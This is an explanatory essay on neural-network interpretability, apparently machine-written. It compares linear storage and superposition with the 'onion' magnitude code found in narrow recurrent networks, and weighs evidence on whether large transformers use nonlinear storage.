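# Nonlinear storage in neural networks: why narrow recurrent networks use it and whether large transformers do

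## Storing information by direction and by size

Each stage of a neural network takes in a list of numbers, called an activation vector, and produces another. The length of the list is the network's width, written *d*. Most work in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, assumes that a network stores each item of information along its own direction in the space of possible activation vectors. Some small networks instead store several items along the same direction and distinguish them by size. Researchers have not settled whether current large language models ever do this, and the answer affects how far the tools used to inspect these models can be trusted.

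The small networks in question are recurrent, which means they read a sequence one token at a time and keep one activation vector, which they update at every step. A token is a word, a piece of a word or, in toy experiments, an arbitrary symbol. Everything the network stores about the sequence has to fit into that one vector. A transformer, the design behind most large language models, keeps a separate activation vector for every token position. Each layer reads this vector and adds its output to it, and researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Before a layer reads the residual stream, layer normalization rescales the vector to a standard size, which matters a lot for any method of storing information that relies on the vector's size. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as that the text is a question or that the second token is *b*.

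### Linear storage and linear readout

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that neural networks hold their features linearly. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace the phrase's popularity to a 2022 paper on superposition by Elhage and colleagues, and they count 612 papers that use it, 447 of them from 2025. Those papers use the phrase in different senses. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, separate two claims that earlier writers often treated as one.

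One claim is about storage. Each feature *i* has a fixed representation vector $a_i$, and the activation vector is the sum of these, each multiplied by the feature's value $z_i$ on the input at hand:

$$f = \sum_i z_i a_i = Az,$$

where the matrix *A* has the representation vectors as its columns. This is linear representation. The other claim is about reading. Each feature also has a probe vector $b_i$, and the weighted sum $\langle b_i, f\rangle$ comes within a small error of $z_i$. Garg and colleagues call this linear accessibility; linear readout is a plainer name. For a yes-or-no feature it is enough that the weighted sum lands above some threshold when the feature is present and below it when the feature is absent.

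Linear readout matters because a network layer begins by taking weighted sums of its inputs, so the next layer can directly use any feature that a weighted sum can recover.

The probe for feature *i* also picks up an amount $z_j\langle b_i, a_j\rangle$ from every other active feature *j*, and these amounts add up to an error called interference. A network with no more features than dimensions can avoid interference entirely by making every probe perpendicular to every other feature's representation vector. With more features than dimensions it cannot, but it can keep the overlaps small by using nearly perpendicular directions, and the total error stays tolerable if only a few features are active at a time. This arrangement, called superposition, is still linear in both senses, and Garg and colleagues prove that it can hold a number of features exponential in the width.

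### The onion representation

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found another arrangement in small recurrent networks that they had trained to repeat random sequences. They named it the onion representation. In its cleanest form the network stores a sequence of *L* tokens as

$$h = \sum_{j=1}^{L} g^{\,j-1} E[t_j],$$

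where $t_j$ is the token at position *j*, $E[t]$ is a vector that belongs to token *t*, and *g* is a number between 0 and 1. The vector for a token is the same at every position. Only the scale changes: the first token goes in at full size, the second at *g*, the third at *g*². If a token occurs twice, the network adds the same vector twice at different scales.

A small case shows what this does to readout. Take *g* = 0.4, a vocabulary of two tokens, *a* and *b*, and sequences of length three, so that the scales are 1, 0.4 and 0.16. Let *E*[*a*] and *E*[*b*] be perpendicular. Every stored vector is then some amount of *E*[*a*] plus some amount of *E*[*b*]:

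| Sequence | Amount of *E*[*a*] | Amount of *E*[*b*] | Is the second token *b*? |
|---|---|---|---|
| aaa | 1.56 | 0 | no |
| aab | 1.40 | 0.16 | no |
| aba | 1.16 | 0.40 | yes |
| abb | 1.00 | 0.56 | yes |
| baa | 0.56 | 1.00 | no |
| bab | 0.40 | 1.16 | no |
| bba | 0.16 | 1.40 | yes |
| bbb | 0 | 1.56 | yes |

The two amounts always add up to 1.56, so the eight vectors lie on a straight line. Any weighted sum of the activations rises, falls or stays constant along the whole line, so a threshold can cut the line in at most one place. One cut anywhere between 0.56 and 1.00 is enough to tell whether the first token is *b*. For "the second token is *b*", the answers along the line are no, no, yes, yes, no, no, yes, yes. No single cut separates them, and the best one classifies six of the eight sequences correctly. For the third token, the answer changes from each row to the next, and the best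 cut classifies five correctly.

Extra width does not help, because the eight points lie on one line regardless of the number of dimensions. Putting the weighted sum through an ordinary neuron does not help either. Garg and colleagues note that a bias and an increasing activation function cannot separate cases that a plain threshold cannot. Several neurons with different thresholds, followed by another weighted sum over their outputs, could separate them, but this takes an extra stage of computation.

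The eight points are all different, so no information is missing. Csordás and colleagues describe how a network can recover the information by a procedure usually called peeling, in which it reads off the largest component, subtracts it, and repeats. For *aba*, the stored amounts are 1.16 of *E*[*a*] and 0.40 of *E*[*b*].

1. The *a* component is larger, so the first token is *a*. Subtract 1 × *E*[*a*], which leaves 0.16 and 0.40.
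2. Now the *b* component is larger, so the second token is *b*. Subtract 0.4 × *E*[*b*], which leaves 0.16 and 0.
3. Only *a* remains, so the third token is *a*. Subtract 0.16 × *E*[*a*] and nothing is left.

Each token can be read only after the ones before it have been subtracted. This suits a recurrent network that produces one token at a time and receives each output back as its next input (autoregressive decoding), because the network can use the returning token to work out what to subtract. In a toy model that Csordás and colleagues built to illustrate the idea, the scale turns negative when the output phase begins, so feeding a token back in removes it from memory.

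The toy model also uses *g* = 0.4, which is small enough for peeling to work. Peeling requires each token to outweigh everything stored after it, even when all the later tokens are the same. The later scales sum to at most *g*/(1 − *g*) of the current one, which is less than 1 exactly when *g* is below 0.5. At *g* = 0.6 the sequence *abbb* fails because the single *a* has weight 1 and the three *b*s together have weight 1.18, so the decoder would start with *b*. A small *g* also makes the scales shrink quickly. At *g* = 0.4 the ninth token has a scale of about 0.0007, so rounding and noise limit the length of the list.

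Trained networks need not follow the formula exactly. *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (2026) applies it to phonemes, the units of sound in a word. The size of a phoneme's contribution was largest at the start of the word and shrank with position, as in an onion model. A pure onion model also keeps each phoneme's direction the same at every position. A "spiral" model, in which the direction turns as the position advances, did better in both settings of the comparison. The two models did about equally well over the first few positions, but from the fourth onward the onion model degraded sharply and the spiral model only gradually. Networks can evidently use both size and direction to store information, so "onion or linear" is too coarse a choice for some of them.

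### A linear sum without a linear readout

Csordás and colleagues present the onion as a counterexample to the linear representation hypothesis. Yet it is a sum of fixed vectors. In the worked example there are six features, "the token at position *j* is *a*" and "the token at position *j* is *b*" for three positions. Give them the representation vectors

$$E[a],\; 0.4\,E[a],\; 0.16\,E[a],\; E[b],\; 0.4\,E[b],\; 0.16\,E[b],$$

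let each feature's value be 1 or 0, and the stored vector is exactly *Az*. The storage claim of Garg and colleagues holds to the letter.

Only the readout claim fails, because the listed vectors for the same token at different positions are parallel. If a probe returns 1 on 0.4 *E*[*a*] to detect *a* in second place, it returns 2.5 on *E*[*a*]. An *a* in first place therefore disturbs the reading by 2.5 times the signal, and this ratio is the same for every probe.

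Similarity in direction prevents linear readout only when representation vectors are exactly parallel or extremely close to it. Garg and colleagues show that representation vectors can point in almost the same direction and still allow linear readout. Their construction adds one large shared vector to each of a set of nearly perpendicular vectors. When the shared part is three times as long as the individual part, any two representation vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.9, but a probe that hardly responds to the shared part can still read the individual ones. An onion has no individual part. *E*[*a*] and 0.4 *E*[*a*] differ only in length, so removing their shared direction leaves nothing for a probe to use.

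Whether the onion violates the hypothesis depends on the definition. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) defines the hypothesis as the claim that a layer represents its features as a weighted sum of associated vectors, which is true of the onion. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah requires that features combine by addition and that scaling a feature's vector change only the feature's intensity. The onion meets the first requirement but not the second, because shrinking the vector for "the first token is *a*" to 0.4 of its length yields "the second token is *a*" at full strength. Olah also considers requiring that a linear function can nearly recover the feature, but he is not confident that this belongs in the definition.

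Lee and colleagues propose calling a feature linearly represented, at a given place in a model and on a given set of inputs, if some linear map predicts it from there with an error below a stated tolerance. By this definition, "the first token is *b*" is linearly represented in the worked example, but "the second token is *b*" is not, unless the tolerance is as loose as 25% (two errors in eight, if all sequences are equally likely). This definition seems right because it distinguishes features that the same vector holds in different ways.

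Much of the remaining disagreement is about scope. Lewis Smith's *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) distinguishes a strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, that networks represent all their features as linear directions, from a weak version, that they represent some features this way. Csordás and colleagues argue only against the strong version. One clear exception is enough to refute it, but doesn't show how common exceptions are.

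### Absolute and relative size

A magnitude code stores information in the size of a component. In an absolute code, the size itself represents the stored value. For example, an attention head, a part of a transformer that moves information between token positions, could record a token's distance from the start of the text by writing a longer or shorter vector in a fixed direction. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports a test for this in a group of heads that write position into the residual stream. The length of what they wrote correlated only weakly with position, at most 0.31 in absolute value. Position instead followed a smooth curve along two fixed axes.

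In a relative code, only the ratio between components matters. The onion vector for *aba* has 2.9 times as much *E*[*a*] as *E*[*b*], and multiplying the whole vector by three does not change that ratio. All eight sequences in the table have different ratios, so rescaling the vector loses no information when the list's length is known, and by this test an onion is a relative code.

Papers differ on whether onion representations are an absolute or a relative code. *Order by Scale*, which demonstrates a relative code for ordered pairs in a small attention-only transformer, classes them as absolute. That label fits a decoder that always subtracts 1, then 0.4, then 0.16. If the vector for *aba* is tripled, this decoder subtracts 1 from 3.48 of *E*[*a*], leaving 2.48 against 1.20 of *E*[*b*], and wrongly produces *a* again. But a decoder that scales its subtractions to the size of the vector still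 recovers *aba*, because the ratios store the list. This matters for transformers because layer normalization removes the vector's overall size before each layer reads it.

Relative codes also make sparse autoencoders harder to interpret. These models learn to express an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* describes dictionary entries, trained on a toy transformer of this kind, whose activation strength corresponds to the order of two tokens, so someone who checked only which entries were active would miss the order.

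### Three positions on large transformers

Csordás and colleagues suspect that a shortage of dimensions produces codes like the onion, and that large language models may face the same shortage because they handle very many features in a comparatively small residual stream. An opposing view is that transformers favor linear storage because the next layer can pick out a linearly stored feature in a single step, though Lee and colleagues call this explanation of linear representations largely speculative. Csordás and colleagues, among others, also argue that the usual tools can find only linear codes. If so, the scarcity of reported magnitude codes in large models is weak evidence that the models do not use them.

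## The case that a shortage of dimensions produces magnitude codes

The idea that networks use magnitude codes because they have too few dimensions comes from an experiment in which Csordás and colleagues trained one kind of recurrent network at six widths. Narrow and wide networks both learned to repeat a list, but they stored it differently, and the narrowest ones used the onion, a magnitude code. A control experiment in the paper's appendix weakens their explanation. How far the argument extends to large language models depends on how much of it still holds given that control.

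### The task and the networks

The network reads one to nine tokens, each chosen at random from a set of 30, and then a special token that marks the end of the list. It must then produce the list in the original order, with each output fed back as its next input. Csordás and colleagues trained the network on a million lists and tested it on 5,000 others. They examined the activation vector when the network stops reading.

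The networks were gated recurrent units (GRUs), a standard recurrent design, with widths from 48 to 1024 and five training runs at each width. All of them solved the task, repeating 95% of lists without error at width 48, 97% at width 64 and 100% from width 128 up.

### How a closing gate gives each position its own scale

At each step a GRU computes a candidate vector $u_t$ from the current token and the previous state, and mixes it with that state:

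$$h_t = (1 - z_t)\odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot u_t.$$

The update gate $z_t$ has one number between 0 and 1 for each entry, or channel, of the activation vector, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The new candidate replaces a channel's old content where the gate is 1, and the old content stays where the gate is 0.

Suppose the gate has the same value in every channel, and this value falls from 1 to 0.29 to 0.10 over three tokens. The first token goes in at full size, and the next two steps shrink it to 0.71 × 0.90 = 0.64. The second goes in at 0.29, and the last step shrinks it to 0.26. The third goes in at 0.10. Each final weight is about 0.4 times the one before it, as in the onion of the worked example. The gate has to close to produce this pattern. If it stayed at 0.5, each new token would halve the weights of the older ones, and the most recent token would have the largest weight.

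In the networks of width 64, the gates closed gradually, in all channels together. At width 1024, each channel closed abruptly, and different channels closed at different positions. An open channel overwrites its content with every token, so a channel that closes after the third token keeps information about that token from then on. Channels that close at the same moment form a slot for one position, and a linear readout can read that slot alone. Both the wide and narrow networks therefore use gates that close as the list goes on, and linear storage differs from an onion only in how abruptly and when the gates close.

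### Three ways of editing the stored list

A picture of the gates suggests a code but does not prove that the network relies on it, so Csordás and colleagues edited the stored vector and checked whether the network then produced the list the edit should yield. They tried one kind of edit for each of three hypotheses about storage.

The researchers first hypothesized that each position has its own subspace, a set of directions that no other position uses. Suppose the network has read *kqrs* and, separately, *mabc*. If the first position has its own subspace, copying the content of that subspace from the vector for *mabc* into the vector for *kqrs* should make the network produce *mqrs*. To find which directions to copy, the researchers froze the network and trained a rotation of the vector, along with an assignment of the rotated dimensions to positions, to make such swaps succeed as often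 as possible.

The next hypothesis is that each pair of neighboring tokens has its own subspace. Pairs suit a network that receives its own output, because it can match the token it just produced to the first half of a pair and then produce the second half. This is not enough for lists with repeated tokens. Edits in this test also copy the token's neighbors, so any network that passes the single-token test passes this one too.

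For the onion, Csordás and colleagues trained a vector *E*[*t*] for each token and a scale for each position. To replace one token at position *j* with another, they added

$$s_j \odot (E[\text{new}] - E[\text{old}]), \qquad s_j = c\,\gamma^{\,j} + \beta j + b,$$

where *c*, γ, β and *b* each hold one trained number per channel. In the earlier worked example, changing *aba* to *abb* would mean adding 0.16 (*E*[*b*] − *E*[*a*]), which turns the amounts 1.16 and 0.40 into 1.00 and 0.56, the stored form of *abb*.

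The share of edits that produced exactly the intended list was as follows.

| Width | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace per token | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Subspace per token pair | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Onion | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

At widths 48 and 64, both subspace edits fail almost completely, while the onion edit mostly works. The onion edit depends on the trained decay of the scales. Fixing γ and β at 1, which removes this decay, lowered accuracy to 21%.

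The onion edit also works on the widest networks, where the subspace edits show that each token has a slot. So a high onion score does not by itself prove that a network stores an onion. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the edit works there because every network closes its gates over the course of the list, and γ differs between channels, so a mixture of fast and slow decays can imitate a set of abrupt closings well enough. The evidence for onions in the narrow networks is that the onion edit works and the subspace edits fail. This evidence would be weak if the subspace method simply did not work on small networks, but the control experiment described below also answers that worry.

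### The argument from counting directions

A network that stores the list linearly needs a distinguishable direction for every combination of token and position. Csordás and colleagues put the number at 300, although 30 tokens times nine positions is 270. Either number is too many to fit into a vector of width 64 without overlap. An onion uses each direction at several scales, so it needs only 30, one per token, and these fit without overlap.

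Csordás and colleagues extend this argument to large language models, which is reasonable on its face. A width of 64 is tiny, but so is the task, and the argument depends on the ratio of the two. The toy task had fewer than five directions per dimension, and that was apparently enough to produce an onion. A language model of width 4,096 with, for example, a million features would have 244 per dimension. If a shortage of dimensions causes magnitude codes, large models should be more prone to them than the GRUs were, and the disappearance of the onion at width 128 and above is only weak evidence about large models. Csordás and colleagues suspect that onions can also arise in transformers and in state-space models, a newer family of recurrent networks, but they did not test either.

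Even if a shortage of dimensions produces magnitude codes, the ratio alone does not determine how severe the shortage is. How much linear storage a given width allows also depends heavily on how many features are active together, and at most nine of the 270 are active on any one list.

### The same networks without feedback

In the appendix, Csordás and colleagues describe a second set of GRUs with the same widths and task. While producing the list, these networks received an uninformative padding token at every step instead of their own output. They therefore could not peel in the usual way, which uses the returned token to determine what to subtract. If 64 dimensions were too few to hold the list linearly, these networks should have failed at width 64.

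They did not fail. The table gives the results for networks without feedback. The linear probe in the last row is a single matrix trained to read the whole list from the stored vector at once.

| Width | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the task | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Subspace per token | 0.06 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
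| Subspace per token pair | 0.18 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Onion | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Linear probe | 0.31 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At width 64, the networks without feedback solved the task perfectly, while the onion networks of the same width scored 0.97. A linear probe read the stored lists of the networks without feedback with 0.89 accuracy, compared with 0.01 for the networks with feedback. The token-pair edit worked 95% of the time, so the subspace method can find subspaces in a network this small when they exist. The results also show that 64 dimensions are enough to store this list linearly.

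The count of 300 directions overstates what linear storage needs, because the tokens in a slot can share dimensions. A readout that picks the highest-scoring token only requires that no token's vector lie inside the convex hull of the others. Even 30 points around a circle satisfy this, although the gaps between neighbors are small. At width 64, each of the nine slots can have about seven dimensions, which leaves plenty of space between 30 vectors. At width 48, each slot can have only about five, and the network also needs to keep track of its place in the list.

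The shortage begins to hurt performance at width 48, where an onion gives an advantage. Networks without feedback averaged 0.88 there, and their five runs varied widely (a standard deviation of 0.11), while networks with feedback reached 0.95 and hardly varied.

The results at width 48 also contain the best evidence for a broader version of the capacity argument. The networks without feedback repeated 88% of lists correctly, but the linear probe reached only 0.31. Much of the information about the list must therefore be stored in a form that one weighted sum per token cannot read, though the network can extract it over nine output steps. The onion edit succeeded only 24% of the time, so this form is not an onion that the edit can handle, and none of the three hypotheses accounts for it. A shortage of dimensions seems to push a network toward some kind of nonlinear storage even when it cannot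 peel, but the spread between runs is a reason for caution.

### What is left of the capacity explanation

Lack of room for any other code does not explain why networks use magnitude codes at width 64. The single-token edit first exceeds 0.9 at width 512 with feedback and at width 128 without it. For token pairs, the widths are 256 and 64. In both tests, feedback quadrupled the width at which subspaces appeared. Width still determines whether a network stores tokens in separate subspaces or by magnitude, but the width at which the code changes depends on what the decoder can do.

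Some networks are wide enough for linear storage but narrower than those that adopt it, and they learn another code. A likely reason is that the onion is easier to learn. All its channels can follow the same gradual gate, whereas slots need channels that shut at different, well-timed positions. Feedback then makes the onion usable. No experiment here distinguishes this explanation from others, such as slots in a narrow network leaving too little margin for error early in training.

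On this reading, the onion requires a list that is large for the network's width and a decoder that removes each item after reading it. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge part of the second requirement. They write that onions suit lists recalled in order or in reverse, but cannot serve as a general memory from which a network fetches any item at any time. Their decoders without feedback, trained on onion vectors of width 64, recovered only a quarter of the lists.

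The extension to language models relies on the first precondition but also needs the second. A language model receives its own output back, as the GRU did, but it handles that output differently. A GRU adds the returning token to the vector that holds the list, where it can cancel a layer. A transformer gives the returning token a new vector at a new position and leaves the old vectors unchanged. A transformer that stored an onion would therefore have to peel it some other way, for instance across several network layers. Most of what a language model keeps in its residual stream is also not a list to recite in order. Many later computations may need the language of a text at the same time, for example, so a code that hides it beneath larger components would be a poor way to store it. The very high ratio of features to dimensions in a language model is thus, on its own, much weaker evidence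 for onions than it seemed before the control. The control weakens the case for other magnitude codes less, since some of those may not need feedback.

### How many layers survive rounding

Another objection to the onion as a way to save space is that it reduces width but requires more precision. At *g* = 0.4, the seventh token has a scale of 0.4⁶, or about 0.004.

Many networks run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with eight significant binary digits. Between 1 and 2, neighboring bfloat16 numbers are 0.0078 apart, so rounding can shift a value by as much as 0.0039. A channel that holds the first token at full size therefore cannot reliably record the seventh. Csordás and colleagues nevertheless found that their networks learned onions easily in bfloat16.

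They suggest that redundant channels act as an ensemble. This is plausible because, if rounding errors in 64 channels are independent, a readout that averages over them reduces the error by a factor of about eight, from 0.0039 to 0.0005. The seventh and eighth tokens (0.0041 and 0.0016) would then be readable and the ninth (0.0007) marginal.

A trained network can also use a slower decay than the toy model. The limit of 0.5 on *g* covers the worst case, and a random list of nine tokens from a set of 30 rarely comes near it. At *g* = 0.6, a later token outweighs the current one only if it occurs at both of the next two positions and once more soon after. With perpendicular token vectors and exact arithmetic, this happens in about 2% of random nine-token lists. The slower decay also raises the scale of the ninth token to 0.017, more than four times the largest rounding error. The onion networks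 of width 64 missed 3% of lists, which could be the result of a similar slow decay that causes some errors but keeps late tokens larger. Since the decay rate differs from channel to channel, some channels may hold mainly the late tokens, which would make the trained code a blend of an onion and slots.

In the capacity argument, the network runs short of directions that a linear readout can tell apart, not of bits. Nine tokens from a set of 30 carry about 44 bits, while 64 bfloat16 numbers have 512 significant binary digits between them. Csordás and colleagues leave open how long a list an onion representation can hold.

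### A stack in the digits of one number

Storing a sequence at successive scales is a much older idea than the onion. Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, used it to prove that a recurrent network of fixed size can compute anything a Turing machine can, and put the size of a universal network at about 1,000 units. This is the extreme case of the capacity argument, because a Turing machine needs an unlimited tape and a fixed number of units can store one only in the digits of their activations.

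They split the tape at the machine's current position into two stacks of bits and stored each stack as one number between 0 and 1, in base 4. The top bit is the first digit after the point, the next bit is the second digit, and so on. A bit of 0 becomes the digit 1, and a bit of 1 becomes the digit 3. For a stack with value *q* and a bit *I*, the operations are

$$\text{push } I:\; q \leftarrow \tfrac{1}{4}q + \tfrac{1}{2}I + \tfrac{1}{4}, \qquad \text{pop } I:\; q \leftarrow 4q - 2I - 1.$$

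The top bit is σ(4*q* − 2), where σ replaces anything below 0 by 0 and anything above 1 by 1.

*Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) gives the stack 1110 as an example, with the top bit on the left. Its value is 3/4 + 3/16 + 3/64 + 1/256, or 253/256. Pushing a 0 onto it divides this by four and adds a quarter, which gives 509/1024, or about 0.497. The top bit is then σ(4 × 0.497 − 2) = σ(−0.012) = 0, matching the bit just pushed. Popping that 0 multiplies the value by four and subtracts 1, which restores 253/256.

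The choice of base matters because the top bit has to be readable. In ordinary binary, 0.1000 and 0.0111 differ in their first digit but are close together as numbers, and longer stacks can be arbitrarily close. No function with a limited slope could turn such a small difference into a clean 0 or 1. In base 4 with only the digits 1 and 3, a stack's value lies between 1/4 and 1/2 if the top bit is 0 and between 3/4 and 1 if it is 1. This gap keeps the top bit readable regardless of what is underneath. The condition that *g* be less than 0.5 serves the same purpose for an onion.

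A GRU channel can closely approximate Siegelmann and Sontag's push. If its gate stays at 0.75, each step keeps a quarter of the old value and adds three quarters of the candidate. The candidate should then be 1/3 for a 0 and as close as possible to 1 for a 1, since a GRU's candidate values never quite reach 1. The onion networks' gates close as they read because these networks must return the first token first, whereas a stack returns the last token first.

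The pop formula contains *I*, the bit being popped. The onion networks get this bit from the returning token, while Siegelmann and Sontag's network uses another unit to compute it from the stack itself. The 2023 paper counts three units per stack: one for the number, one for its top bit and one that registers whether the stack is empty. A network can therefore peel without feedback in principle, but it needs extra units and extra steps. The GRUs without feedback never learned to do it, perhaps because a GRU has only one round of computation between outputs.

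Siegelmann and Sontag's construction shows that a network can compute with magnitude codes, but not that training will find them, because they set the weights themselves. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) points out that the proof assumes unlimited precision and running time. With the eight significant bits of bfloat16, a single number can hold only four stack entries. *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (2026) implements the construction in current software. One of its networks checks whether parentheses balance by keeping the unread input on one stack and the unmatched open parentheses on the other.

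### Later work on recurrent networks

The closest follow-up to the GRU experiment is *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, which examines a width-128 LSTM, another gated recurrent network. An earlier project had trained it to repeat the 30,000 most frequent English words as strings drawn from 42 phonemes. The researchers ran onion edits, subspace edits and edits based on their spiral model, in which a vector's direction can turn as its size shrinks.

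| Edit | Result is not a real word | Result is a real word |
|---|---|---|
| Subspace per phoneme | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Subspace per phoneme pair | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Onion | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| Spiral | 0.72 | 0.93 |

The subspace edits failed here, as they did in the narrow GRUs. An LSTM keeps two vectors, a hidden state and a cell state, and the code was entirely in the cell state. Editing the cell state alone worked about as well as editing both, and editing the hidden state alone never worked. Three untrained networks of the same design showed no decline in size with position, so the decline comes from training rather than the LSTM architecture. The turning of the direction also matters, since adding it to a purely decaying scale raised accuracy from 0.64 to 0.72. Adding the same rotation to the original onion formula, whose linear term already makes the direction drift, lowered accuracy from 0.65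 to 0.62.

This result extends the finding to a second architecture and to non-random sequences, but provides little evidence about the cause. The paper covers only one network width, and the project that trained the network chose the smallest model that repeated the training words perfectly, so the network was near the limit of its capacity. The paper proposes testing the capacity explanation by checking whether wider networks turn the direction further at each position, until successive positions are perpendicular. If they do, the spiral is an intermediate stage between an onion and slots.

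*Temporal Rank in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) compares an ordinary recurrent network, one with an orthogonality constraint on its recurrent weights, and a "shift" network that the paper introduces. The width of all three is proportional to the length of the sequence, which leaves room for a fixed number of dimensions per time step. On the adding problem, where a network must add two marked numbers from a long sequence, only the shift network succeeded at lengths of 100 and 250. Enough room for slots therefore does not guarantee that training produces a memory that works. This is consistent with the GRU results, where slots appear only at widths larger than the width at which they would fit.

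A network that is short of dimensions can also drop features instead of storing them in a magnitude code. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes experiments by Sharma and colleagues on recurrent networks that have to report each input after a fixed delay. With *d* features and a delay of τ steps, the state must track *d*(τ + 1) combinations of feature and age, the same kind of count as the 270 combinations of token and position. At width two, the networks kept five features with no delay, three at a delay of one step, two at a delay of two, and one beyond that. They dealt with the shortage mainly by dropping features, which the GRUs could not do because the repeat task counts a list as wrong if a single token is missing. A language model predicting ordinary text can drop a rare feature with very little loss of accuracy, so even a severe shortage of dimensions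 need not lead it to a magnitude code.

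## The case that linear storage is cheaper for a large transformer

A network that is short of dimensions has a reason to compress, but it must later unpack whatever it compresses. The main argument against nonlinear storage in large transformers is that unpacking takes too much computation. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) made this argument in *Toy Models of Superposition*, which popularized the current account of superposition. They expected superposition to be common and nonlinear codes to be rare, partly for arithmetic reasons and partly, by their own account, on intuition.

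### Reading a feature in one step

In a transformer, linear readout benefits every later layer, not just the next one. Each layer has attention heads and a feed-forward network, a set of neurons that work on one token position at a time. Both read the residual stream through weighted sums. If layer 3 writes a feature along its own direction, any neuron or head from layer 4 onward can read it with its own weights, without a layer in between having to process it first. A neuron also applies a nonlinear function to its sum, which in toy models is usually the ReLU. The ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0.

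Elhage and colleagues add that simple layers produce linear storage anyway, because a neuron that matches a template fires more strongly when the match is better. They also expect linear storage to generalize better. A neuron that reads "the text is in French" from one direction can still do so when the text covers a subject that never appeared in French during training. By contrast, a neuron tuned to find *b* in second place in an onion can fail if the first token changes.

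A small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello gives this view some support. Lee and colleagues recount that linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62–75% accuracy, which looked like nonlinear storage. Linear probes for whether the stone belonged to the player about to move reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers. The legal moves depend on which stones belong to that player, so the network had computed the feature in a form that later layers could use directly.

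### Packing two numbers into one

In an appendix, Elhage and colleagues describe what they consider the simplest nonlinear compression scheme. It packs two numbers *x* and *y*, each between 0 and 1, into a single number *t*:

$$t = \frac{\lfloor Zx \rfloor + y}{Z},$$

where *Z* is a whole number and the brackets mean rounding down. The scheme divides the range of *t* into *Z* segments. The choice of segment records roughly where *x* lies, and the position within the segment records *y*. To unpack, the network multiplies *t* by *Z*. The whole part gives the segment and the fraction gives *y*.

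The table shows what happens when noise adds 0.01 to *t*, if *Z* = 3 and the reader uses the middle of the segment as its estimate of *x*.

| *x* | *y* | *t* as written | *t* with noise | *x* as read | *y* as read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.533 | 0.543 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.660 | 0.670 | 0.83 | 0.01 |

In the first row, the error in *y* is three times the noise, and *x* is unaffected. In the second row, the noise moves *t* across a segment boundary, so *y* comes out at the wrong end of its range. With random inputs, such a crossing happens about 2% of the time.

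Without noise, the packed scheme stores two independent random inputs with a total mean squared error of 0.009, compared with 0.083 for the best single linear number. Noise of 0.01 raises the packed error to about 0.031, mostly through the 2% of cases where it pushes the value across a boundary, and noise of about 0.035 removes the advantage. Interference between superposed features acts as this kind of noise. In 4,096 dimensions two random directions overlap by about 0.016, so five other active features of similar size would typically be enough to cancel the gain, unless the network wrote *t* at a larger scale. Superposition and nonlinear packing therefore both draw on the same limited tolerance for noise.

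Nonlinear storage also uses neurons. A ReLU network cannot round down exactly, so it has to replace each jump with a steep ramp. Elhage and colleagues estimate that packing and unpacking together take 12 neurons per segment. They found that the scheme begins to beat linear compression at three segments, even with fairly wide ramps, which is 36 neurons by that estimate.

The estimate is generous, because eight neurons are enough. A ramp takes two ReLU neurons, and a staircase with three levels has two ramps, so four neurons can write *t* and four more can recover the staircase from it. The fraction is then 3*t* minus the staircase, a weighted sum that needs no more neurons. If *x* is a yes-or-no feature, the network can write *t* without any neurons by adding *x* and *y* at different scales, and two neurons can separate them again.

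Repeated use is the larger problem for nonlinear storage. Once a layer has unpacked *x* and *y* onto their own directions, they take up two dimensions again, so the network no longer saves space. If layers 12, 15 and 20 all need *y*, either the unpacked copy stays in the residual stream from the first use onward, or each layer unpacks *y* separately, which takes extra neurons and adds a delay of one feed-forward step each time. Elhage and colleagues conclude that compression is probably worthwhile only to save space across many layers.

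Superposition avoids the delay because a neuron's own threshold can filter out small interference while it computes. Researchers have found it harder to show that trained networks compute on superposed features than that they store them. *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) describes a 2025 toy model that was meant to compute more ReLU functions than it had neurons, but turned out not to do so in superposition. The paper trains a version of that model with a loss based on the fourth power of the errors and argues that this version does compute in superposition.

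Elhage and colleagues use an example with one dimension and two features that are always active. They admit that this is close to the worst case for superposition, which works best with many dimensions and rarely active features. They suspect that superposition also works better at scale but call this "just intuition". Garg and colleagues point out that nonlinear decoding could in theory need fewer dimensions when many features are active, but the decoder in the classical result solves an optimization problem for every input, which no single layer can do.

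### Peeling an onion inside a transformer

The same analysis applies to an onion, whose resource requirements grow with the length of the list. This example uses the nine-token lists from the GRU experiment, with 30 possible tokens, perpendicular token vectors and *g* = 0.4, and omits layer normalization.

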